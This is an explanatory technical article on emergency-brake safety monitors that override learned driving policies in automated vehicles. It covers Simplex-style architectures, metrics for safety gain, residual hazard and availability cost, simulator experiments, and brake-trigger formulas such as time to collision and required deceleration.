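# Emergency-brake overrides of learned driving policies: collisions prevented and availability lost

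## The learned driver, the safety monitor and the emergency brake

An emergency-brake override is a safety mechanism in an automated vehicle driven by a neural network. The network, called the learned driving policy, turns sensor readings into a planned path, or directly into steering, throttle and brake commands. A separate component, the safety monitor, checks what the policy is about to do. If the monitor finds that a collision is imminent, it discards the policy's command and brakes. More generally, an override is any case in which the monitor replaces the policy's action with its own.

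Engineers add the monitor because they cannot prove that the policy is safe. The policy learns from examples, so nobody writes down the rules it follows. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Synergistic Simplex* that the mathematical methods for proving properties of neural networks do not scale to the large networks that drive cars. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that, while complete verification is not possible, checks during operation have to complement the testing done beforehand. However, a monitor sometimes brakes unnecessarily, which delays the passengers and forces the driver behind to react to an unexpected stop.

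### One control cycle

The car that Bansal and colleagues built in the driving simulator CARLA illustrates the sequence. Cameras and a lidar record the surroundings. The lidar measures distances with laser pulses and delivers a new measurement twice a second. The policy is a published network named TransFuser++. It uses the images and lidar points to produce a list of detected objects, an estimate of the lanes, a short series of waypoints and the control commands to follow them.

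The monitor runs in parallel with the policy, using an older, purely geometric algorithm that groups neighbouring lidar points into obstacles. The algorithm detects solid objects ahead without trying to classify them. The monitor then checks these obstacles against the policy's detections, the car's speed and the commands being sent to the wheels. The check fails if the policy has missed an obstacle that matters at that speed.

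A switch passes the policy's command through unchanged if the check succeeds and replaces it with a braking command if the check fails. In Perception Simplex, the earlier design on which this one is based, the monitor could only command a full stop, and it braked for obstacles anywhere in its field of view. The newer version brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for those in a neighbouring lane, and ignores the rest. Before braking, it can also send the violated constraint back to the driving software and request a new plan. TransFuser++ has no input for such a constraint, so the team had to test that feature separately, with a different planner in a different simulator.

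The last step is the release, when the policy gets control back. Without it, the car would stay under its fallback for the rest of the trip. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) describes a monitor that can switch to the fallback and back again. It supervises a vision-language-action driver, a network that takes in images and text and outputs driving actions.

### Why the monitor is simpler than the policy

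The arrangement is older than learned driving. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois and a co-author of *Synergistic Simplex*, pioneered it as the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was first meant to let engineers try new, complicated controllers on safety-critical machines and update control software while the machines ran. Simplex has three parts: a high-performance controller with no guarantee, a simpler controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers have to design the switching rule for each application because the architecture doesn't supply a general one.

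Safety engineers call a closely related design doer/checker. The doer drives and the checker can stop it. If the design is sound, only the checker needs the most rigorous and expensive engineering. This saves work only if the checker is much smaller than the doer.

The safety monitor can be smaller than the learned driver because checking an answer usually takes far less work than finding one. The driver has to choose a lane, a speed and a gap in traffic, and read signs and other people's intentions, while the monitor only has to establish whether one proposed path hits anything. Certified control, a design from MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), is based on this difference. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), who developed it, describe the monitor, the sensor hardware and the low-level controls as a "small trusted base" on which the safety of the whole car rests. They concede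 that complex perception makes even a monitor hard to verify, so in their design the main controller submits evidence with each action for the monitor to check.

The monitor's independence matters most in perception. Traditional monitors assumed that the system perceived its surroundings correctly and checked only its decisions, according to the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025). That approach no longer works with a learned policy, because if the network overlooks a pedestrian, a monitor that relies on the network's list of objects will miss the pedestrian too. The monitor therefore needs separate sensors, or at least separate rules for reading them. Bansal and colleagues let the monitor use the policy's lane estimate, provided that the estimate does not depend on the obstacle detection being monitored. They rule out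 anything that feeds the policy's obstacle detector, because a single fault could then disable both the detector and the monitor. In their own car, the policy and monitor both rely on lidar, so they are independent more in their algorithms than in their hardware, and the analysis assumes that no sensor fails.

Koopman, Kane and Black, in *Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety* (2019), explain that a simple checker permits only safe situations, but not all of them. For example, it may keep a wide buffer around every obstacle to simplify the calculation, and so keep the car out of an alley that is only slightly wider than the car. The geometric lidar detector, by contrast, can miss real obstacles. It guarantees detection of an obstacle at distance *x* only if the obstacle's height *y* satisfies *y* ≥ *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm.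 Obstacles farther away must therefore be taller to guarantee detection, which limits the speed at which the car is certain to stop in time.

### Vehicles and platforms in 2026

The clearest production example is the Mercedes-Benz CLA, which runs NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software. Kani, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, describes an end-to-end AI driving system with a "parallel classical safety stack" beside it. According to NVIDIA, the AI does the core driving and the classical software adds redundancy and guardrails. A diagram in an NVIDIA product brief (2025) shows the vehicle's controls receiving either a validated plan from the AI model or a fallback plan from a conventional chain of perception, prediction and planning. The fallback can therefore be another path as well as a stop. For robotaxis, NVIDIA offers the Halos operating system, whose guardrails it describes as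 "deterministic, rule-based functions", including automatic emergency braking. Neither Kani's post nor the brief gives a figure for how often the classical software takes over.

The robotaxi operators Zoox and Waymo also check their main driving system with a second one, but the second system is not purely rule-based. Zoox (2026) describes an extra collision check that uses its own perception and algorithms to determine whether a planned trajectory is safe. Zoox's job advertisement *Software Engineer* (2026) adds that this system's perception combines interpretable geometric algorithms with deep learning. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that verifies the trajectories the learned model generates. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls that layer AI-based, although the limits it enforces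 are physical constraints and traffic laws. A monitor with learned parts can recognise more than a geometric one, but it loses some of the simplicity that justified trusting it, so its makers have to measure its errors.

### Four outcomes on one street

Four things can happen when a car with such a monitor drives down a side street at 30 km/h and approaches a delivery van stopped half in its lane.

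| Outcome | What the policy plans | What the monitor does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention, no hazard | To slow down and pass the van with a metre to spare | Finds the path clear | The car drives on |
| Justified intervention | To go straight on, because the network failed to detect the van | Detects the van and brakes | The car stops short of the van |
| False intervention | To slow down and pass the van with a metre to spare | Applies a buffer wider than a metre, counts the van as an obstacle in the path and brakes | The car stands behind a van that it would have passed |
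| Missed hazard | To pass close behind the van, because the network failed to detect its lowered tail lift | Fails to detect the lift, which is too low for the lidar algorithm at that distance, and brakes late or never | The car hits the lift |

A justified intervention and a false one look the same to a bystander, who in either case might see a car brake hard behind a van. Whether the intervention was justified depends on what the policy would have done next, which the braking prevents anyone from observing. To tell the two apart, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually in a simulator.

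The definition is also stricter than everyday language. If the policy would have braked half a second later, and in time, the override was a false intervention even if there really was a van in the lane. An error by the network does not by itself justify an override either. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a network that mistakes a tree for a street lamp, which makes no difference to how the car drives. A monitor that stopped the car at every such error would be excellent at detecting mistakes but would cause needless stops. Much of the research literature scores monitors on the errors they detect, so its false-positive figures do not translate directly into needless stops.

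### Safety, reliability and availability

A component can be reliable, in that it keeps doing what its designers said it would do, without making the car safe, because the car may still hit someone or cause others to crash. In the tail lift case, the monitor may have been perfectly reliable. The lidar worked, the software ran on time, and the detector found everything its guarantee covers, but the car still hit a steel plate. Koopman, Kane and Black likewise point out that passing a health check shows at best that a driving system operates as designed, and the design may be unsafe.

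Availability is the extent to which the vehicle can continue its trip, measured as time moving, distance covered or trips completed. A robotaxi that never leaves the depot avoids collisions but has no availability. Ferreira and colleagues list high availability as a separate requirement from keeping the system out of dangerous states, and their example shows how a crude monitor can reduce it. A simple laser sensor cannot distinguish a pedestrian, for whom the car should stop, from a moving vehicle, for which it need only slow down a little, so a cautious designer using that sensor has to make the car stop for both.

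A vehicle can make a series of safe decisions and still fail to complete its trip. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that earlier monitoring work focused on collisions, drivable areas and single manoeuvres. Its framework instead checks whether a command still allows the vehicle to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget.

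### When a stopped car is in danger

A monitor of this kind treats stopping as the safe response to every emergency. This is correct for obstacles ahead. Bansal and colleagues prove that their car avoids such obstacles below a certain speed, assuming that the brakes work and every obstacle is static. The guarantee also holds for objects moving away from the car, and they conclude that it applies to highways where a barrier separates oncoming traffic. Yet Ferreira and colleagues name the highway as a place where emergency braking might be unsafe. Both can be right, because the proof covers only collisions with objects in front of the car and assumes that nothing approaches it, which excludes a lorry closing in from behind.

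Sudden hard braking can cause a crash from behind. At 100 km/h, a driver following one second behind has a gap of 28 metres. If that driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, their car travels 42 metres before its brakes come on, so it hits the car in front even if both cars brake equally hard. A Zoox recall from March 2025, on file with NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, concerned software that may have "braked unnecessarily hard" and so raised this risk.

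Other dangers depend on where the car stops. In a narrow street, it may block the only lane, so that other drivers cross into oncoming traffic to get past or a fire engine cannot get through. In the middle of a junction, it blocks vehicles whose light is about to turn green, whereas the same braking command a few seconds earlier would have stopped it safely at the stop line. A monitor that tests only for obstacles ahead does not account for where the car will stop.

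### The difference from driver-assistance braking

Many ordinary cars have automatic emergency braking, which uses much of the same technology as the override. In those cars, however, a human drives, and the system brakes when the driver seems to have missed something. If the system fails to react to a pedestrian, the driver may still brake, and if it brakes for the shadow of a bridge, the driver can press the accelerator and carry on.

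Engineers call that kind of mistake a ghost brake, and they aim to make it very rare even with a human at the wheel. In *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, Topan, Anand and colleagues give an illustrative target of one high-speed ghost brake per 10,000 hours, or about one every 27 years for a car driven an hour a day.

A learned policy takes the human driver's place, but it must not be able to override the emergency brake as a human can by pressing the accelerator. Designers are tempted to allow this because the policy often has more information about the scene and could cancel many needless stops. Koopman, Kane and Black warn against it. A policy that can send the monitor a "trust me, this is OK" signal can also send it when the policy is wrong, and the monitor exists for those cases. As a thought experiment, they propose assuming that the policy is malicious and knows every detail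 of the design, then asking whether it could compromise safety. If it could, the policy also needs high-integrity engineering, which removes most of the advantage of a separate monitor.

The CLA falls between the two cases. Its AI software drives, but NVIDIA classes the system as Level 2++, an industry label for advanced driver assistance, so a person at the wheel supervises and can overrule it. A robotaxi has no supervising driver on board. Zoox's remote staff can approve or suggest another route when a car asks for help, but the company says they do not drive it. After a false intervention, the car therefore depends on its own release rule or on remote staff to get moving again.

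## Defining safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Before building an emergency brake, a team should specify how many of the policy's collisions it must prevent and how much driving the car may lose as a result. To make those numbers meaningful, the team must also define harm, progress, and how long after a braking decision it will keep counting them. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) offer a general way to do this in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. They developed it for networks that interpret camera images, but it works equally well for a whole learned driving policy.

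### Returns and the three metrics

The method compares a car that follows the policy alone, the same car with the monitor attached, and an imaginary version of it with perfect perception. Guerin and colleagues assume the imaginary car always drives as safely, and gets as far, as the situation allows.

Each version gets two scores for a given situation, a safety return and a mission return. Each return is the sum of a reward from the next moment to the end of the test. For example, the safety reward could be −1 during a collision and 0 otherwise, and the mission reward could be 1 while the car moves and 0 while it stands still. The safety return for a braking decision therefore includes the penalty for a crash that happens three seconds later.

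Let S be the average safety return and M the average mission return over all the situations the car will meet, weighted by how often it meets them. Then:

- Safety gain = S(policy with monitor) − S(policy)
- Residual hazard = S(perfect perception) − S(policy with monitor)
- Availability cost = M(policy) − M(policy with monitor)

When the first two lines are added together, the term for the monitored policy cancels out:

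Safety gain + residual hazard = S(perfect perception) − S(policy)

The right-hand side is the policy's original hazard, which does not depend on the monitor, so a team can turn a safety target into a requirement for the brake. If the policy alone would collide in 8 of every 1,000 encounters and the target allows 2, the brake needs a safety gain of 0.006. It must prevent three quarters of the collisions and cause none. Retraining the policy changes its original hazard, so the team has to repeat the calculation. Guerin and colleagues warn that a monitor's results hold only for the model and conditions tested.

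Residual hazard excludes unavoidable collisions, because the car with perfect perception has them too. In *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to a lidar-based emergency brake. They simulate an ideal brake that reacts at the first possible moment and do not count a collision against their monitor if the ideal brake could not avoid it. In their test with objects crossing the car's path, collisions were unavoidable by this standard in 93,840 of 200,000 trials.

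Engineers cannot average over every situation a car will meet, so they use a finite set of test cases and estimate the returns from the information they have. If the test set contains more fog or pedestrians than the road does, the metrics will be wrong for the road even if they are calculated correctly.

### Ten encounters by hand

Suppose the car meets a van blocking half its lane in each of ten tests. For each test, the safety return is 1 if the car avoids a collision and 0 if it does not. The mission return is 1 if the car gets past the van, and 0 if it crashes or stays stopped behind the van until the test ends.

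| Encounters | Policy alone | Monitor | Safety return without and with monitor | Mission return without and with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Passes the van | Does nothing | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 6 and 7 | Passes the van | Brakes | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 8 and 9 | Hits the van | Brakes in time | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 10 | Hits the van | Does nothing | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The average safety return is 0.7 for the policy alone, 0.9 with the monitor and 1.0 with perfect perception. The safety gain is therefore 0.2 and the residual hazard is 0.1, which add up to the original hazard of 0.3. The average mission return falls from 0.7 to 0.5, so the availability cost is 0.2.

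Now suppose that in encounter 7 the driver behind reacts too late and hits the braking car. The monitor has then prevented two collisions and caused one, so the average safety return with the monitor drops to 0.8, the safety gain halves to 0.1 and the residual hazard doubles to 0.2. If the monitor caused more collisions than it prevented, the safety gain would be negative.

The availability cost depends just as much on what happens after the stop. Suppose nobody hits the car from behind, and in each of the four encounters with braking it soon drives on, losing only 5% of its mission return. The mission returns with the monitor then add up to 5 + 4 × 0.95 = 8.8, compared with 7 without it. The availability cost is −0.18, because a car that brakes for the van and then drives on gets farther than one that hits it. The two needless stops on their own add 2 × 0.05 / 10 = 0.01 to the availability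 cost, but this isn't visible in the overall figure, so the progress lost to false interventions is worth reporting separately.

### When the metrics become recall, miss rate and false-positive rate

In the table above, each metric is a number of encounters divided by ten. The safety gain divided by the original hazard is the monitor's recall, the share of harmful cases in which it intervened. Here that is 0.2 / 0.3, or two thirds. The residual hazard divided by the original hazard is the miss rate, which is one third. The availability cost divided by the share of harmless encounters is the false-positive rate per encounter, which is 0.2 / 0.7, or about 29%.

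Guerin and colleagues show that scoring monitors on a labelled set of images works under two conditions. The safety return must drop only when the network makes an error and the monitor misses it, and the mission return must drop only when the monitor raises an alarm although the network has made no error. Many researchers score monitors this way because they don't need a vehicle to do it.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured these quantities for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. On 2,212 test images, the original hazard was 0.202. Three monitors combined had a safety gain of 0.097, a residual hazard of 0.105 and an availability cost of 0.311. They caught 48% of the images on which the network was wrong and rejected 39% of those on which it was right. The network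 was wrong on only about a quarter of the images they rejected. Dario and colleagues conclude that this availability is too low for a safety-critical system.

The simplified scoring gives every error the same weight. In Guerin and colleagues' example of a road-sign classifier, reading a 30 limit as a 20 limit counts as much as reading a stop sign as a 30 limit.

It also leaves out any harm that a false alarm causes. In the version of encounter 7 with the crash from behind, recall is still two thirds and the false-positive rate is still 29%. Guerin and colleagues found a large effect of this kind when they tested a monitor for a drone choosing an emergency landing site. The monitor's safety gain was 0.805 when they scored it on recognising unsafe sites, but only 0.108 when they scored where the drone landed, because rejecting a good site sometimes left the drone with a worse one.

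Finally, the simplified scoring does not account for time. A false alarm on one camera frame counts as one frame in the score, even if it stops the car for a minute.

### The pedestrian experiment in CARLA

Guerin and colleagues measured how much the choice of scoring matters for an emergency brake. In the CARLA driving simulator, a car drives along a city street until a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The car stops when YOLOv5, a published object-detection network, detects a pedestrian inside a fixed zone ahead.

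The team added a monitor that stops the car if either of two checks raises an alarm. The first check looks for low contrast in the camera image, which may result from fog or a blurred lens. The second looks for implausible changes in detected objects between frames, such as an object suddenly appearing in front of the car.

They ran the scenario 53 times, for 220 frames each, while corrupting the camera images with twelve kinds of fault. These included smoke, rain, sun flare, noise, shifted pixels and missing image blocks, most at several strengths. Then they scored the monitor in two ways. The first used the simplified returns, counting an error on any frame where the network missed an object or reported one that did not exist. The second used collisions with the pedestrian for the safety return and the number of frames in which the car was moving for the mission return.

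| Scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and movement | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor looks good when judged by detector errors, but poor when judged by accidents and driving time. The network was wrong on about 25% of frames (0.187 + 0.060), and the monitor caught 76% of those while raising a false alarm on 9% of the other frames. Without the monitor, 15% of the runs ended in an accident. The monitor prevented only half of these accidents and removed 80% of the car's driving time.

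The availability cost rose so much because the monitor raised an alarm on about a quarter of all frames (0.187 + 0.065), and the first alarm, correct or not, stopped the car for the rest of the run. Even a correct alarm could be useless, since a detector error on an empty stretch of road endangers nobody.

The safety gain fell because few detector errors lead to a collision. Catching three quarters of the frames the detector gets wrong does not prevent a collision if the monitor misses the ones just before the pedestrian reaches the car. In the runs that still ended in a collision, the monitor cannot have raised an alarm before the impact, because any alarm would have stopped the car.

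These accident figures rest on very few events. Fifteen per cent of 53 runs is 8 accidents, of which the monitor prevented about 4. If the 8 accidents are treated as a random sample, this result is compatible with a true share of prevented accidents between 16% and 84%.

The scenario also has no following traffic, so hard braking can never cause a rear-end collision. The simulated car stops instantly, from one frame to the next, which makes the brake look more effective than a real one would be. Pan and colleagues instead simulate a brake that does nothing for 0.2 seconds and then builds up to 7.5 m/s². With that brake, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs more than 15 metres to stop, so an alarm when the pedestrian is 10 metres away comes too late to prevent the collision.

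The other simplification, ending the run at the first stop, inflates the availability cost. After a false alarm at frame 30, the car loses the remaining 190 frames, or 86% of the run. If it could drive on after 20 frames, it would lose 9%. But with alarms on a quarter of all frames, even a car that stood still only during the alarms would lose roughly a quarter of its driving time. Ending the run also overstates the safety gain, because a car that stopped for good before the pedestrian appeared cannot hit anyone.

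The 0.800 also comes from driving with deliberately corrupted images. If such faults affected one trip in a hundred, they would add only 0.008 to the availability cost over all trips. False alarms on the other 99 trips would then matter more, and the experiment was not designed to measure them. The reversal is still informative because both rows of the table describe the same monitor in the same scenario.

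### Choosing what counts as harm

A score based on accidents must also specify which accidents count. In *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026) added a camera-based brake to a learned policy for a simulator competition called AlpaSim. Under the competition's rules, a front or side impact reduces the score for a scene to zero, but a crash from behind only stops the car from earning further progress. In the first set of runs, the brake cut scenes with an at-fault collision from 35 to 12 out of 150, while scenes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind rose from 15 to 25.

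The safety gain is 23/150, or 0.15, if only at-fault collisions count as harm. If crashes from behind count equally, the total falls from 50 to 37 and the gain is 13/150, or 0.09. Hiratsuka and colleagues acknowledge that the competition's scoring favours cautious braking and that crashes from behind would be a severe hazard on a real road. The safety gain should include these crashes for a brake that will operate in traffic.

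A safety return can also account for severity. In *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) score a collision by the share of its speed the car lost before impact. A car that brakes from 50 to 20 km/h before hitting something scores 0.6, whereas counting only prevented collisions would give it 0.

Stopping can also count as harm. *CoSafe* (2026) describes a roadside system that can take control of automated vehicles when it predicts danger. Its definition of a safe scene excludes stalling and deadlock as well as collisions and stop-signal violations. Under that definition, a needless stop reduces both the safety return and the mission return. This makes sense if the stopped car endangers others, for example by blocking a junction. If the stop only delays the car's passengers, counting it in both returns makes the brake look worse than it is.

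### Three ways to label an intervention false

Whether an intervention was false depends on what the policy would have done without it. Engineers mainly judge this by checking for a perception error, simulating the same situation without the brake, or asking experts.

A stop can be labelled needless if the network made no perception error. This label is easy to assign because it requires only the network's output and the correct answer, but it can mislead in both directions. For example, a needless stop counts as justified if the network happened to be making a harmless error at the time, such as mistaking a tree for a street lamp.

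The opposite mistake, recording a needed intervention as a false one, is more dangerous. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows how it can arise. The study tested Alpamayo-1.5, a policy that reasons in text before it plans a path, in simulated scenes where the car ahead stops. In 24 of the scenes the policy had to brake to avoid a collision, and in 13 of those it hit the car. In a separate test in CARLA, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the network's internal signals whether there was an obstacle in the lane. Yet in every scene with an obstacle 8 to 12 metres ahead, the policy planned paths that ran into it. Its plans depended mainly on how fast the car had been going. A monitor that braked in such a scene would prevent a collision, but a team looking only for perception errors would find none and record a false intervention.

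An intervention can be counted as false if there would have been **no collision without the brake**. Engineers test this by rerunning the situation with the monitor switched off. This test matches the definition most closely, but only if the rerun uses the real policy. Pan and colleagues instead let the car continue at constant speed. A driving policy would often have slowed down by itself, so some interventions they count as justified would be false for a car with a competent policy.

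The constant-speed assumption also left hardly any harmless cases in one of the two tests, in which the vehicle ahead brakes. A car that never slows down almost always hits a braking vehicle, so only 18 of the 200,000 trials ended without a collision. The monitor braked in 4 of these, a false-positive rate of 22% per trial, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 48%. Precision in the same test was 99.99% because nearly every trial was dangerous. The test with crossing objects is more informative because it contained 71,497 harmless trials. The monitor braked in 799 of them, or 1.1%.

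A single run without the brake may not show whether an intervention was justified, even with the right policy. Hiratsuka and colleagues ran their policy twice without the brake in the same 150 scenes, and 38 scenes scored differently the second time. The two sets of runs used different graphics hardware, which may explain part of the variation. Repeating the run without the brake several times and using the share that ends in a collision is more reliable. If the policy crashes in 3 of 10 repeats, an intervention in that scene is neither simply justified nor simply false, and the 30% can be included directly in the average returns.

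The label also doesn't show how much damage a false intervention did. Three scenes that Hiratsuka and colleagues' policy had completed with full marks ended in an at-fault collision when the brake was enabled. Random variation could account for some of these collisions, but a team that only counted false interventions would miss them.

**Expert review.** Nobody can repeat the situation on a real road. Betschinske and Peters (2025) point out that the comparison is straightforward in simulation but much harder with recorded drives, because measurements are uncertain and the human driver may have intervened. Engineers often ask people to judge the recordings instead, but Wang and colleagues report that reviewers with different tolerance for risk disagree about borderline cases.

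Repeated simulation with the actual policy is the best basis of the three for specifying and tuning a brake. Perception errors are useful for finding out why a monitor failed, and expert review is useful for checking the simulated labels against real events.

### A fuzzy monitor scored under two labels

In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) used the three metrics to compare several monitors for a network that detects vehicles and other objects. Their own monitor learns readable rules that link conditions such as weather, time of day, brightness and blur to the network's reliability. They call it fuzzy because an image can partly match a set of conditions.

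The team trained the monitors on 6,127 photographs from BDD100K, a public collection of driving images, and set aside 2,626 for testing. They tested on the 87% of these that fell within the conditions they had approved for the network, about 2,285 images. They scored every monitor twice. The first score counted any missed object as an error, and the second counted only hazardous misses, where the network had overlooked a stopped car ahead.

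| Monitor | Any miss: gain | Any miss: residual | Any miss: cost | Hazardous miss: gain | Hazardous miss: residual | Hazardous miss: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.236 | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 0.185 | 0.290 | 0.208 | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.391 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.206 | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.396 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.442 | 0.050 | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 |
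| Fuzzy monitor | 0.018 | 0.397 | 0.014 | 0.0000 | 0.0050 | 0.032 |

The hazardous-miss figures do not support Salvi and colleagues' conclusion that their fuzzy monitor can improve safety because it combines a low residual hazard with a low availability cost. The monitor rejected about 73 harmless images and none of the roughly 11 hazardous ones. Its safety gain was therefore zero, and the residual hazard was low only because hazardous misses were rare to begin with. Salvi and colleagues attribute the low gain to the approved conditions, which left little hazard to remove. That may be true, but in such conditions the monitor reduces availability without improving safety.

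The neural network had the highest gain on hazardous misses, but it raised an alarm on 77% of all images. Random alarms at that rate would catch about 77% of the hazardous ones, and the network caught 85%, or about 11 out of 13. With so few hazardous images, that difference could easily be due to chance.

The table's figures are also inconsistent with the identity. For the same detector and images, gain plus residual hazard should be equal in every row. For any missed object, the sums range from 0.396 to 0.475, so the monitors' results are not strictly comparable, and small differences between them mean little.

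Both scores treat each photograph separately, but a collision develops over time. Salvi and colleagues calculate that a crash would follow only if the network missed the stopped car in 14 consecutive frames. The tracking software would lose the car after 9 missed frames, and after 5 more it would be too late to brake.

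## Setting the condition that triggers the brake

An emergency brake needs a rule for deciding when a collision is near. Most rules calculate one quantity from the distance to the obstacle and the speeds involved, and trigger the brake when it crosses a threshold. Common choices are time to collision, required deceleration, the brake threat number, and the minimum safe distance from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of careful driving. Wang and colleagues instead learn the trigger from large amounts of recorded driving.

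### Time to collision

Time to collision (TTC) is the distance to the obstacle, *d*, divided by the closing speed, *c*:

TTC = *d* / *c*

*Development and Simulation-based Testing of a 5G-Connected Intersection AEB System* (2021) gives 2 seconds as the usual threshold, but a fixed threshold suits only a narrow range of speeds. A car travelling at speed *c*, *T* seconds from a stationary obstacle, must decelerate at *c* / 2*T* to stop in time if it brakes at once. With 2 seconds left, the required deceleration is a gentle 2.1 m/s² at 30 km/h but 6.9 m/s² at 100 km/h, which is close to what a car can achieve on a dry road. Slippery roads need a higher threshold because the car takes longer to stop, and the same paper describes a brake that raises the threshold as friction falls.

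Time to collision also fails when a car follows another too closely. If a car drives 10 metres behind a lorry, both at 80 km/h, the closing speed is zero and the time to collision is infinite. If the lorry then brakes at 6 m/s², the time to collision takes 0.7 seconds to fall below 2 seconds. If the car's own brakes take hold 0.4 seconds after that, the car must brake at 9.5 m/s² to avoid the lorry, which is harder than most cars can brake.

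The review *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) states that time to collision is much less valid at intersections under most motion-prediction methods. Where paths cross, a small change in speed by either driver can turn a predicted collision into a near miss.

### Required deceleration

Required deceleration measures how hard the car must brake to avoid the obstacle. Hiratsuka and colleagues used it for the brake they added to their learned policy. They allow 0.4 seconds for the system to react, during which the gap shrinks by 0.4*c* metres, and they want the car to stop 2.5 metres short. Subtracting both from the distance gives the usable gap, *g*:

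*g* = *d* − 2.5 − 0.4*c*

A car that brakes from speed *c* at a constant rate *a* stops after *c*² / 2*a* metres. Setting this distance equal to *g* and solving for *a* gives the required deceleration:

*a*_req = *c*² / 2*g*

Their brake fires when *a*_req exceeds 3 m/s² or when no usable gap remains. For a moving obstacle, *c* is the closing speed, and the formula treats the obstacle's speed as constant.

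At 50 km/h towards a stationary obstacle, *c* is 13.9 m/s and the reaction distance is 5.6 metres. The formula becomes *a*_req = 96.5 / (*d* − 8.1), so thresholds of 2, 3 and 6 m/s² trigger the brake at about 56, 40 and 24 metres from the obstacle. The table shows what happens if the car then brakes as hard as the road allows. The last column describes a harmless approach, in which the policy would have braked at a steady 2.5 m/s² and stopped 5 metres short of the obstacle without the override.

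| Threshold | Fires at | Time to collision | Dry road (7.5 m/s²) | Slippery road (4 m/s²) | Harmless approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 56 m | 4.1 s | Stops 38 m short | Stops 27 m short | False intervention |
| 3 m/s² | 40 m | 2.9 s | Stops 22 m short | Stops 11 m short | Does not fire |
| 6 m/s² | 24 m | 1.7 s | Stops 6 m short | Hits at 24 km/h | Does not fire |

As a car approaches an obstacle from far away, its required deceleration passes 2 and 3 m/s² before it reaches 6. A lower threshold therefore triggers every intervention that a higher one would, plus new ones, some justified and some false. Braking earlier leaves extra distance, which prevents collisions when something else goes wrong, such as poor grip or a late detection. A lower threshold doesn't help with a pedestrian who first appears 20 metres ahead, because the required deceleration then exceeds all three thresholds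 at once.

The false interventions occur in approaches that the policy was about to handle. In the harmless approach, the 2 m/s² trigger fires at 56 metres, before the policy would start braking at 44 metres. The 3 m/s² trigger does not fire because the required deceleration peaks at 2.7 m/s². Hiratsuka and colleagues found the same trade-off when they compared settings on recorded simulator runs.

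The gap the policy normally leaves when it stops also affects when the trigger fires. If the same policy stopped 2.5 metres from the obstacle instead of 5, the 3 m/s² trigger would fire as soon as the car had slowed to 43 km/h, because the formula adds 0.4 seconds of travel at the current closing speed even when the brakes are already on. A team should therefore test the trigger on the policy's ordinary stops, such as those behind a queue at a red light, before tuning it on emergencies.

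Removing the stopping margin would avoid that problem but create another at low speed. At 3 km/h, the deceleration needed to stop a car without a margin reaches 7.5 m/s² only in the last 5 centimetres before contact. A lidar that scans ten times a second could miss those 5 centimetres, since the car moves 8 centimetres between scans.

Close following remains a weakness because the required deceleration is also zero when both vehicles drive at the same speed. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* covers a version for following traffic that accounts for the lead vehicle's braking. The monitor then has to estimate that braking from a series of distance measurements, which amplifies their noise. Errors in closing speed matter more than errors in distance because the formula squares the closing speed. Overestimating it by 10% raises the required deceleration by at least 21%.

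### Reasons to wait

Some designers add conditions that delay the brake. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) describes a brake for cars that exchange data by radio. The brake fires only if the predicted crash point lies within the car's stopping distance and the time to collision is below a cap, for example 2 seconds. The paper includes the cap because the earlier the brake fires, the more likely it is that the situation would have resolved itself.

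If the brake is gentle, the cap can make a collision unavoidable. At 50 km/h, a brake limited to 3 m/s² has to start at least 2.3 seconds before the collision, so a 2-second cap makes it start too late. A full-force brake needs less time, so the cap rarely affects it.

*Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025) reconstructs real crashes in simulation to find out why the brake fired too late. Possible reasons include late detection, a cap of this kind, and a rule that holds the brake back as long as the driver could still steer around the obstacle. Such a rule makes sense for an attentive human, but a learned policy will not steer around an obstacle it has failed to detect.

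### The brake threat number

The brake threat number (BTN) divides the required deceleration by the deceleration the car can achieve:

BTN = *a*_req / *a*_available

A brake threat number of 1 means the car must brake as hard as it can. If it can decelerate at up to 7.5 m/s², the thresholds in the table correspond to values of 0.27, 0.4 and 0.8.

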